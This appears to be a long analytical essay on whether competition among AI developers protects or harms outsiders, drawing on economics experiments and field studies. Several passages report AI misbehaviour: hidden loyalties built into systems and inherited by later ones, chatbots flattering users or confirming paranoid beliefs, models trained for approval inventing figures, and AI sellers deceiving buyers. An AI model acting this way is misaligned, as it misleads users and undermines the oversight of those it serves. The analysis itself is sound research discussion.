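- An executive at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems. Those systems would pass it on to the next generation they helped to design, and eventually to systems that the army bought.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that far surpassed everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

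Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if one project leads the field than if several are about equally capable. If many people have access to the best systems, they can keep one another in check. An outside auditor with equally good AI is more likely to find a hidden loyalty in a system. An army that buys from several developers does not depend on the honesty of any one of them. Forethought therefore recommends that armies use several suppliers, and that governments avoid merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary.

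The best argument for having many AI developers is that it could prevent people from losing influence, which would protect outsiders as well as customers. But this protection is incomplete. Four rival companies could each have a chief executive with sole control of the company's best system, especially once AI had replaced the researchers who might have warned others. Competition also does little to restrain a head of state who already commands the army. If a president demanded robots that put presidential orders above the law, a developer that refused could lose the contract to one that agreed.

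Rivalry between countries might even help create an obedient robot army. Forethought expects military competition to push governments into deploying autonomous weapons before they have adequate safeguards. It also thinks a government that taxes AI companies instead of citizens would face weaker resistance to a coup. Gradual disempowerment could therefore make it easier to seize power suddenly, because fewer people would have to cooperate.

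Catching up with the leader also creates risks. The forum post *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* argues that competitors and open models will probably match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment.

Competition among AI developers can reduce the risk that one group seizes power, but it can also hasten gradual disempowerment. Seizing power with AI is easiest when one group has far better AI than everyone else, and strong rivals make that less likely. Gradual disempowerment happens because AI becomes cheaper and more useful than people, whoever supplies it. Four evenly matched developers could prevent one another from taking control while selling employers and governments AI that lets them do without people.

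A monopoly would slow the replacement of workers only by charging more, and it would hold much more power itself, so faster replacement under competition is no reason to prefer one. The concentration of power in one developer and the loss of people's influence to AI call for different remedies. A country could keep several developers in business and still require, for example, that people command its soldiers and decide its court cases.

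### Resistance that the scenario leaves out

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers it unrealistic that a society would slide into powerlessness with little resistance, as the scenario describes. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People notice what is happening, form movements and change the course of a technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones.

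Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has strong traditions of job protection and social security, China's ruling party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrived. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity".

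This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or worldwide, but a weaker reason to doubt the underlying mechanism. The screenwriters had power because the studios needed scripts, and under the third premise this kind of need will shrink. The machine-breakers, whom the textile and farm owners needed less, had little lasting effect. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

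Duvenaud expects resistance but thinks it could backfire. He argues that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and could spend every day blocking roads, a government would restrict protest to keep the state functioning. It would also have one less reason to leave people free, since it would no longer need them to get to work. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that people could permanently lose control of AI. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely that outcome is, and neither can measure it.

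Experience gives some support to the argument about national differences. Countries with generous labour protection have traded for decades with countries that have very little, and have kept much of that protection. Competition between states evidently leaves governments some choice. It is harder to say whether they would have as much choice in a contest over AI weapons.

### Whether AI will spread slowly enough

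Another objection is that AI will change society slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In their view, even after a model can do a task in a test, hospitals and banks will take decades to reorganise around it, which gives workers and laws time to adapt. They expect people to spend more of their working time instructing and supervising AI. They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business, so competition would often reward companies for keeping people in charge.

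This contradicts the claim that competition punishes human oversight. Which view is right depends on whether oversight saves more than it costs. In the delivery example, the reviews cost 5%. A company that keeps its reviewers wins if they prevent mistakes that would have cost 8%, but loses to one that drops them if the AI improves until they prevent only 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first situation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the second. Both could be right at different times or in different industries.

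AI's abilities have grown quickly since 2025, which makes the second situation more likely in work such as programming. But the view of AI as a normal technology is about adoption, so employment figures test it better than benchmarks do.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses labour markets, and the group RAISE US. In November 2026 the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The researchers found that the missing jobs resulted from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

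New graduates appear to feel the effect most. The US Census Bureau's working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that graduates from the fields most exposed to AI had 5 percentage points lower initial employment and 13% lower earnings, partly because they moved into worse-paid sectors. This fits the prediction that people will lose the chance to build skills even before AI fully replaces the work.

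These figures support the third premise only modestly. The Burning Glass researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The rest of the economy also added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar work shrank, so American employers needed more people overall. Gradual disempowerment requires overall demand for human work to fall, which has not happened. The figures also don't show whether competition caused the change, since a monopolist might have stopped hiring too.

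### Whether ownership and law could preserve influence

Wiblin raised the objection to Duvenaud that people might stop working and still keep their influence if humans own all the AI systems, because the profits would flow back to humans and make them richer and more powerful than before.

Duvenaud replied with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections, and could see the new industries growing, but most of the new wealth went to other people. English kings once held nearly absolute power and became figureheads. He argued that owners who neither understand nor run a vast machine economy would depend on others to keep respecting their property rights. But he admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" about why people couldn't collect a small share of the income forever.

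The aristocrats' decline is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, because they gradually lost their position relative to other people but most of them stayed comfortable. A more immediate problem with ownership is that many people own very little. Profits that go to humans could go to only a few thousand of them, and everyone else would need the law to give them a share.

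Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues support progressive taxes on AI revenue and rules requiring human oversight, but they warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens have leverage over their government today because it needs their taxes. If they lived on government payments instead, they would lose much of that leverage and the government would gain leverage over them. Duvenaud adds that people who live on a fixed pool of payments have a reason to silence one another, because any group that argues successfully for more leaves less for the rest.

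A law passed while people still have influence might outlast the conditions that produced it, as many constitutional rights have. This possibility is a good reason to reject the claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But it doesn't show that competition among AI developers would produce such laws or spread ownership widely, and developers that expect to profit from automation have reasons to lobby against both.

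### What users reward in chatbots

Explicit influence includes the choices customers make. If users preferred AI that strengthened their own judgment, competing developers would have a reason to build it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the study's four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

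Sharma and colleagues studied a narrower kind of disempowerment, that of one person in one situation. A conversation disempowers a user to the extent that it leaves her with false beliefs, with moral judgments that are not her own, or with actions that conflict with her values. One can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for these effects. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and checked a sample of the ratings against human judgments.

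Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the chatbot could seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot agreed with users who believed that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

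Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. But it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

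If developers compete for users' immediate approval, they have little reason to remove the flattery and false certainty that users enjoy. Regret could correct some of the problem, because a user who sends a disastrous message written by a chatbot may switch to a competitor, but users who never discover the mistake have no reason to switch.

The ratings are limited evidence because they come from one company's users, who chose to leave feedback, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers. The study did not measure whether people were losing influence over the economy or the state, but the ratings suggest that customers' choices often don't push developers towards AI that supports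 human judgment.

Some of these conversations also affect people outside them. When the chatbot risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what someone else thought or felt. It might tell a woman that her partner was clearly a narcissist, or that she had to leave him. The partner took no part in the conversation and can't give it a bad rating.

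## Laboratory experiments on competition and harm to outsiders

In the price example with two AI firms, the outsider's safety depended on whether buyers would give up a little money to spare a stranger a larger loss. For *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) built almost the same market in a Zurich laboratory, where students traded for real money.

### A market with a harmful and a harmless product

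Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five third parties, who made no decisions. Everyone started each round with 100 points.

1. Each seller chose one product to offer and set its price. The harmful version cost nothing to make, and the harmless version cost 10.
2. The buyers entered one at a time in random order, saw which offers remained, and bought one product or none. Either version was worth 50 to a buyer.
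3. Each sale of the harmful version took 60 points from one third party. A sale of the harmless version took nothing.

Sparing a stranger a loss of 15 Swiss francs cost 10 points, or 2.50 francs. Each group played 24 rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined everyone's earnings. Sellers were anonymous and could not build a reputation.

The harmless version made up 44% of sales. If people had cared only about their own earnings, they would have traded only the harmful version, at a price of about zero. The harmless share was 50% in the first three rounds and then stayed between 42% and 46%. By the end, buyers were paying about 5 points more for the harmless version, so they and the sellers each bore roughly half of its extra cost. Even so, the average third party lost about a third of her points in a round.

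Bartling and Weber also ran markets with eight sellers instead of six. Prices fell, and the share of harmless products rose to 54%. They ran only six or seven markets of each kind, so the increase could easily be chance, but there was no sign that more competition hurt third parties. Bartling and Weber suggest that lower prices left buyers with more money to spend on harmless products. A later experiment by Bartling, Valero and Weber fits that explanation, because buyers with higher incomes chose harmless products more often.

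However, six sellers competing for five buyers is already a competitive market, so the comparison is between strong and slightly stronger competition. Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2019), in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied weaker competition by having pairs of firms choose between a harmful and a harmless product and letting some pairs coordinate their choice. Coordination made the two firms' products more alike but had no significant overall benefit.

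The participants' country made a much bigger difference than the number of sellers. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2013) added a study in China to an expanded version of the paper, which appeared in a journal under the same title in 2015. Swiss and Chinese participants showed the same concern for strangers when choosing outside a market, but in the market the Chinese participants traded the harmful version significantly more often. Bartling put the harmless version's share at 15% to 20% in China and about half in Switzerland in an interview with Le Goff in *Sustainable Consumption*.

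The market rules were the same in both countries, so the difference probably came from what people considered acceptable in business. Those views can change quickly. When Chinese participants could first discuss whether selling the harmful product was acceptable, the harmless product's share rose to nearly 50%. The University of Zurich reports that discussion made no difference when participants could avoid it.

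### Whether trading weakens concern for others

The best-known experiment on this subject, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), concluded that markets make people more willing to harm third parties. It used surplus laboratory mice that were due to be gassed. Participants first watched a film of mice suffocating. Some then decided alone, once, whether to take €10 or save a mouse, and 46% took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and a mouse was killed if they made a deal. Over ten rounds, 72% of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%, according to Discover Magazine's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

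But the traders had ten rounds in which to give in, while the people who decided alone had one. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. In their version, taking the money cancelled a 60-franc donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's surgery. This table gives the share of people willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less:

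| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding outside a market | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Repetition had a large effect on the results, but the market had almost none. The ten-round figures count anyone who accepted 10 francs or less even once. The share who did so in their typical round is 57% both inside and outside the market. Most people's standards varied from round to round, perhaps because a generous choice in one round made them feel entitled to a selfish one in another.

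Falk and Szech had also treated falling prices in the larger market as a sign of moral decay. *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2016) used the same kind of market to compare trades that cancelled a donation of measles vaccine with trades that harmed no one else. Prices moved in almost the same way in both cases, and fell whenever sellers outnumbered buyers. Concern for the children who would miss the vaccine led some people to refuse to trade at all, which reduced the number of trades. By the same reasoning, falling AI prices are not evidence that developers have become less careful.

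In these experiments, each person could make only one trade per round, so refusing to trade usually prevented some harm. Traders could not take over the business that a more careful rival turned down, which is the option that matters most to an AI developer. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) varied that limit. Five buyers and five sellers traded units that each cancelled a vaccine donation of about €1.50, and the last few units earned them almost nothing. The share of people who tried to make these nearly worthless trades was 16% when each person could trade one unit, 32% when each could trade three, and 83% when any single trader could supply or buy everything. In the last case, the donations had no visible effect on how people traded.

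The participants rated the trades as about equally inappropriate in all three markets. The difference was that each of them could now reason that somebody else would make the trade anyway. Groups made up entirely of people with average concern for the donations behaved in the same way, so a few ruthless traders were not to blame. Participants also left these markets underestimating how much the others cared.

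AI developers are more like the traders who could supply everyone. A developer can copy its model at almost no cost and, if it has enough chips, serve most of the customers that a more cautious rival loses. In the Zurich market a careless seller could take only one buyer, so Bartling and Weber's result looks too hopeful as a guide to AI. Ziegler and colleagues' traders, however, could only sell a harmful product or not trade, while a developer can often make its product safer and still sell it.

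Ziegler and colleagues also found somewhat less concern for outsiders in their one-unit market than in individual decisions repeated just as often. This conflicts with the leprosy experiment's result, so the dispute over Falk and Szech's original claim isn't quite settled.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Research teams had used different experiments and reached different answers, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many teams to test the same question. They received 95 designs, picked 50 at random and ran the 45 for which the teams delivered working software. In January 2022 they assigned 18,123 people online to these designs, about 400 to each. Every design compared a competing group to a non-competing group.

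On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If you picked at random one person who had competed and one who had not, the competitor would have behaved less morally about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

Results varied widely around the average. When Huber and colleagues used each team's own analysis, they found at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour in eight designs and improved it in two. Sampling error accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, however many people took part.

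One reason is that "competition" and "moral behaviour" can mean many things. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those who competed earned a 70p bonus if they reported more than an opponent, so cheating helped them win. In another, the fastest worker in a group of 25 won £10, and then everyone decided how much of 50p to give to charity. A third design awarded symbolic medals and measured whether people would pay to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

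Huber and colleagues sorted the designs by the kind of behaviour measured, whether winners earned money, and whether bad behaviour helped people win. Together, these three features explained no more than about 6% of the variation in true effects. The other teams' ratings of the designs' quality explained almost none of it. In four designs, people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, which may have exaggerated some results. The remaining variation probably comes from smaller design choices and the ways they combine, but 45 designs are too few to separate their effects.

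For outsiders, the spread of results matters more than the average, because it shows that any single experiment, including Bartling and Weber's or Falk and Szech's, is weak evidence about competition in general. Twenty-three of the designs measured cheating or deception, and nine measured generosity to other participants. Only nine measured gifts to charity, whose beneficiaries are outsiders. The average effect of 0.085 should therefore not be taken as the amount by which competition makes AI developers less careful.

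### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested AI models instead of people. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model further on the winners. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. The trained model then competed against its original version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

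Training usually helped the models win. After text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of the social media contests against its original version, and Llama won 54.9% of the elections and 55.9% of the sales. Qwen barely improved at sales, winning 50.5%. The share of messages with each kind of harm changed as follows:

| Harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
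| Campaign statements with invented figures | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Posts with invented figures | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou's summary highlights a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. The summary omits that Llama's rate fell. It also pairs some gains with harms from a different model, such as Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in campaign disinformation.

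"Disinformation" here meant only figures that GPT-4o flagged as absent from the source material, so a correct figure from elsewhere would also have counted. In one example, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography. On average, populist language still rose by 19% and misleading sales pitches by 18%. The frequency of invented figures in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

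The harms would also fall on different people. A misleading sales pitch hurts the shopper who believes it. She did not choose the AI model, but she is the shop's customer and can buy elsewhere next time. A false campaign statement can hurt people who never read it or didn't believe it, because the winner governs them too. A post that glamorises a dangerous stunt mostly endangers its readers, while one that encourages violence endangers other people. El and Zou counted messages but did not measure injuries, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the damage would reach outsiders.

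The experiment also did not compare competition with monopoly. A company with no rivals that wanted more clicks could train its model in the same way. The experiment shows what can happen when a developer trains a model to win approval, and competition matters only if it gives developers a stronger reason to do so.

Other researchers seem not to have repeated this exact experiment, but a much larger one with real people had a broadly similar result. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The trade-off was not inevitable, since another kind of training raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points with almost no change in persuasiveness.

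Experiments in which AI models trade with one another suggest that price competition can undermine safeguards. In the simulated online shop of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a warranty scheme cut deception by AI sellers almost to zero when they faced higher fees or heavy debts, but during a price war they deceived buyers about as often as they did without the scheme. The victims were customers, but outsiders could also suffer if AI does the buying as well. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI buyers based their decisions mostly on price and let AI sellers get away with widespread fraud. In Zurich, only the consciences of the buyers and sellers protected third parties. A purchasing agent that considers only price would remove the buyer's part of that protection, unless its owner told it to consider harm to others.

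### How a laboratory market differs from an AI company

Buyers in the main Zurich experiment could see which product would hurt someone. In some further markets, Bartling and Weber hid this information behind a button. Buyers pressed it 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost 1 point, or a quarter of a franc. The share of harmless products stayed at about 40% in both cases, apparently because the buyers who cared were also the ones who looked. A person choosing a chatbot, however, cannot easily find out whether the developer shortened a test for biological weapons risks, and a label that says "safe" may mean little.

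The harm in Zurich was also certain, and it fell on someone in the same laboratory. The victims of a skipped safety test may never learn what caused their loss, which probably makes them easier for buyers and managers to ignore.

The sums were also small. Someone who spends 2.50 francs to protect a stranger might not give up a month's lead in a market worth billions. Even in the laboratory, buyers chose the harmless product less often when its price rose.

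Perhaps the largest difference from the AI industry is that the Zurich sellers could not go out of business. A seller who sold nothing kept her 100 points and came back for the next round. She also answered to no one, while the head of an AI company spends investors' money and may lose funding or the job by being more careful than rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts that ethical suppliers copy their competitors when behaving well would mean running at a loss, but these experiments never put a seller in that position for long.

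Laboratory behaviour carries over to ordinary life to some extent. Bartling describes a study by Ernst Fehr in which fishermen in Brazil who cooperated more in a laboratory game also used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape. But each fisherman chose his own net. Businesses that must attract customers to survive, such as garages that test cars' emissions, are a closer match for AI developers.

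## Field studies of competition and outsiders in other industries

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do the testing. The garage's customer is the driver, who wants a pass regardless of what her car emits, because she may face expensive repairs if it fails. The outsiders are the other people who breathe the exhaust. They want an honest test because the pollutants can damage lungs and worsen children's asthma.

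*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28,001,355 of these tests, which 11,423 facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010, to find out whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars that should have failed.

### Why a garage would pass a dirty car

The state set the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. Most of them also did repairs, which were worth far more than tests. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and about half of garages' revenue from such work is typically gross profit. Failing a car could bring in some repair work at once, but the driver could take the car elsewhere for a second test, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

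Cheating was easy on some cars. The test reads the car's computer, which stores a fault code when it detects a problem. A mechanic can erase the codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had enough driving time to check the car again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made this kind of cheating much harder.

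### How the researchers separated leniency from cleaner cars

Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Because garages might cluster where people own newer cars, they compared cars of the same make and model and adjusted for age, mileage, neighbourhood and year of test. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate.

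The effect looks small partly because 93% of cars passed anyway. On average, each rival turned roughly one in 80 of the remaining failures into a pass. The first rival seemed to have about three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

Some facilities tested only their own fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. Rivals also made little difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around. The most convincing comparison is between older cars and newer ones, because the newer cars faced a stricter rule. Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for cars up to model year 2000, and by almost nothing for later ones. If drivers near competing garages looked after their cars better, the effect would be unlikely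 to stop at one model year.

Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation, because garages choose where to open. They estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. They equate the extra pollution to a million additional cars, which looks too high. Even if every wrongly passed car belonged to the dirtiest 1%, which emit about 20 times the average, the extra pollution would equal that of about 780,000 average cars, spread over four years.

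New garages responded most strongly to competition. They had few regular customers and no way to offer an introductory discount, and 40% of them closed within a year. Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom. But newcomers with no rivals were stricter than established garages by almost a full point, so by these figures they were more lenient only when they had five or more rivals nearby.

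AI customers sometimes want the harmful version too. A man who wants a fake sexual image of a colleague will prefer the generator with the weakest filter, and she is harmed without being a customer, like the people who breathe the exhaust. A new developer with few users may be especially tempted to supply him. But it can also attract users with low prices, which the garages could not do, and a well-known developer has more reputation to lose than a corner garage.

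### What happened in Sweden, where prices were free

Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts that competition worsens conduct when buyers like the harmful feature and sellers cannot change the price. New York fits that prediction. Sweden, by contrast, let inspection stations set their own prices when it ended a state monopoly on car inspections in 2010. It also barred them from doing repairs. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021), parliament expected the change to lower prices and increase choice while maintaining high standards of road safety and environmental control.

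Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million car inspections between 2010 and 2015, when the number of stations grew from about 190 to 422. Stations with more rivals passed a larger share of cars. In an earlier version of the study, part of Habte (2018), *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, one more rival raised the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points. About 29% of cars failed, so each additional rival eliminated 1.5% to 3% of failures. That share is at least as large as in New York, though Habte counted rivals over a much wider area. The number of stations rose fastest in growing towns, which may also have had newer cars, so part of the increase in pass rates could be due to newer cars rather than leniency.

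Drivers gained from the reform. Habte found that stations facing more competition stayed open longer, and estimated that the shorter drive to a station was worth about 100 kronor to the average car owner. Other road users got none of these benefits and had to share the road with cars that had passed a looser inspection.

Letting stations set their own prices probably didn't solve the problem because the test costs so much less than the repairs. A strict station could inspect a car for free and still lose a driver who faced a large repair bill, so it would have to pay her to come. Developers of free chatbots have the same difficulty, but those selling to businesses have more room to cut their prices.

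### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating, and a good rating lets it borrow more cheaply. Investors read ratings for free, and regulators use them to decide which bonds insurers and pension funds may hold. Agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share the ratings. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds an overrated bond has never dealt with the agency.

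Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. A third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this difference in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study how the two older agencies reacted. Where Fitch grew faster, Moody's and S&P's ratings went up and became a poorer guide to investors' view of a bond.

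S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's market share was low, companies with S&P's riskier "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with its safer grades. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Company accounts predicted default as well as before, so the companies had probably not become harder to judge.

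Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the reward for a good reputation. An honest rating agency gives up some business today because it expects trust to bring in more later, but a third agency takes some of that later business. Mistakes also come to light slowly, since many bonds take ten or twenty years to mature.

American researchers have not settled whether Fitch's growth caused the decline. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the evidence, testing it against the opposing view that agencies protect their reputations however much competition they face. A study across many countries supports Becker and Milbourn's side. It found that global agencies gave more inflated ratings after they lost market power, according to HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work.

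The effects of competition seem to depend on who pays. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition had good effects on stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and whose short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong.

The closest parallel in AI is a safety auditor that the developer chooses and pays. Auditors competing for developers' business would have a reason to report good news. If the danger were a rare disaster, years might pass before anyone discovered their mistakes. More competition among auditors would then make outsiders less safe, however many developers there were.

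### Cars that pollute more than the law allows

In 2015, Volkswagen was found to have cheated on nitrogen oxide tests with 11 million vehicles. Its software could detect when a car was being tested and change how the car ran. Cutting these emissions tends to make an engine less efficient, and buyers have almost no way to check how much a car emits.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes how Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra looked for similar misconduct across the industry. They used roadside sensor readings from 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. They measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose.

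More competition was associated with more misconduct, but tighter legal limits had almost twice the effect of both kinds of competition combined. Carmakers made more effort on expensive models, whose profit margins covered the cost, and on low-powered models, whose buyers cared less about acceleration.

A later version, *The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers' Non-compliance* (Hu, Chopra and Chen, 2017), covers 148,837 vehicles from 42 carmakers. "Non-compliance" is the safer word because a car can exceed the limit on the road without containing software designed to cheat. Vanderbilt, Hu's university at the time, reports that non-compliance was again higher among carmakers whose models had closer substitutes. The pressure here came from rivalry, but carmakers have also harmed outsiders through agreements with one another.

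AI safeguards can likewise annoy users who have no way to check them. Hu and Chopra also advise relaxing emissions limits until regulators can detect violations, and they predicted 9% to 11% less misconduct after the European Union doubled its limit. That advice is less useful, because a car that obeys a loose limit can pollute more than one that breaks a strict limit.

### How competition narrowed pay gaps

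Competition has a better record when the harm costs the firm money. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that an employer who prefers men loses money by passing over capable women to hire more expensive men. A firm can afford to do this indefinitely if its rivals are weak, but under strong competition it eventually loses business to employers who hire on merit.

Until the 1970s, only twelve American states let banks open branches freely. The others lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years, which provided a test of competition's effects. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after a state deregulated, and women's by 3%. A woman who had earned $70 for every $100 a man earned would then earn about $68 for his $88, or 77% of his pay instead of 70%.

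The comparison accounted for national trends in bank pay and for changes in other workers' pay in the same state. Black (1999) also reports in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* that women's share of managerial jobs in banking rose by about 4 percentage points.

Bank employees are outsiders to the loans and accounts that banks sell, and they lost income when competition increased. Banks protected from competition had shared their profits with staff, mostly with men, and competition removed much of that profit. Women lost less than men did and moved into better jobs.

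Black also describes a study with Elizabeth Brainerd of manufacturing between 1977 and 1994. When imports' market share rose by 10 percentage points, the unexplained pay gap between men and women narrowed by about 6.6% more in industries that a few firms had dominated than in industries that were already competitive. But trade as a whole lowered women's relative wages, and the decline in discrimination only partly offset this.

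In *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov (2014) found that competition among banks raised the relative wages of Black workers outside banking where employers were strongly biased. It did so by improving banking, which made it easier for new firms to enter other industries.

All these workers had labor to sell, so a rival employer could profit by hiring an underpaid woman, but nobody earns money by protecting a stranger from dirty air or a fake image. The closest AI parallel is therefore hiring software. An employer whose software rejects good applicants loses them to competitors, which gives it a reason to fix the bias. But if all the employers use the same model, no competitor hires the applicants it rejects.

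### Factories whose neighbours benefited

Factory pollution is a harder test, because most neighbours sell the factory nothing. Simon and Prince (2016), in *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases*, studied thousands of industrial plants over five years. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 100% for a monopoly, 25% for four equal firms and 20% for five. Each one-point drop in the index was associated with a drop of nearly 2% in a plant's toxic releases. At that rate, the five-point drop from four equal firms to five would correspond to nearly a tenth less pollution from each plant.

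Plants seem to have polluted less partly because they produced less and partly because they cleaned up more. When production moves to a rival's plant, some pollution may move with it. Simon and Prince found no evidence that total pollution rose, but the people near an existing plant benefit most clearly. Simon and Prince also found no sign that buyers' dislike of pollution explained the improvement.

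In the most concentrated industries, more competition may increase pollution. *Does Competition Prevent Industrial Pollution?* (2019) found that toxic releases rose with market concentration up to a threshold and then fell. Frontier AI, with three or four leading developers, could be on either side of that threshold. Competition is also unlikely to reduce AI's pollution by lowering production while demand grows this fast, because a new rival will probably add data centres rather than empty existing ones.

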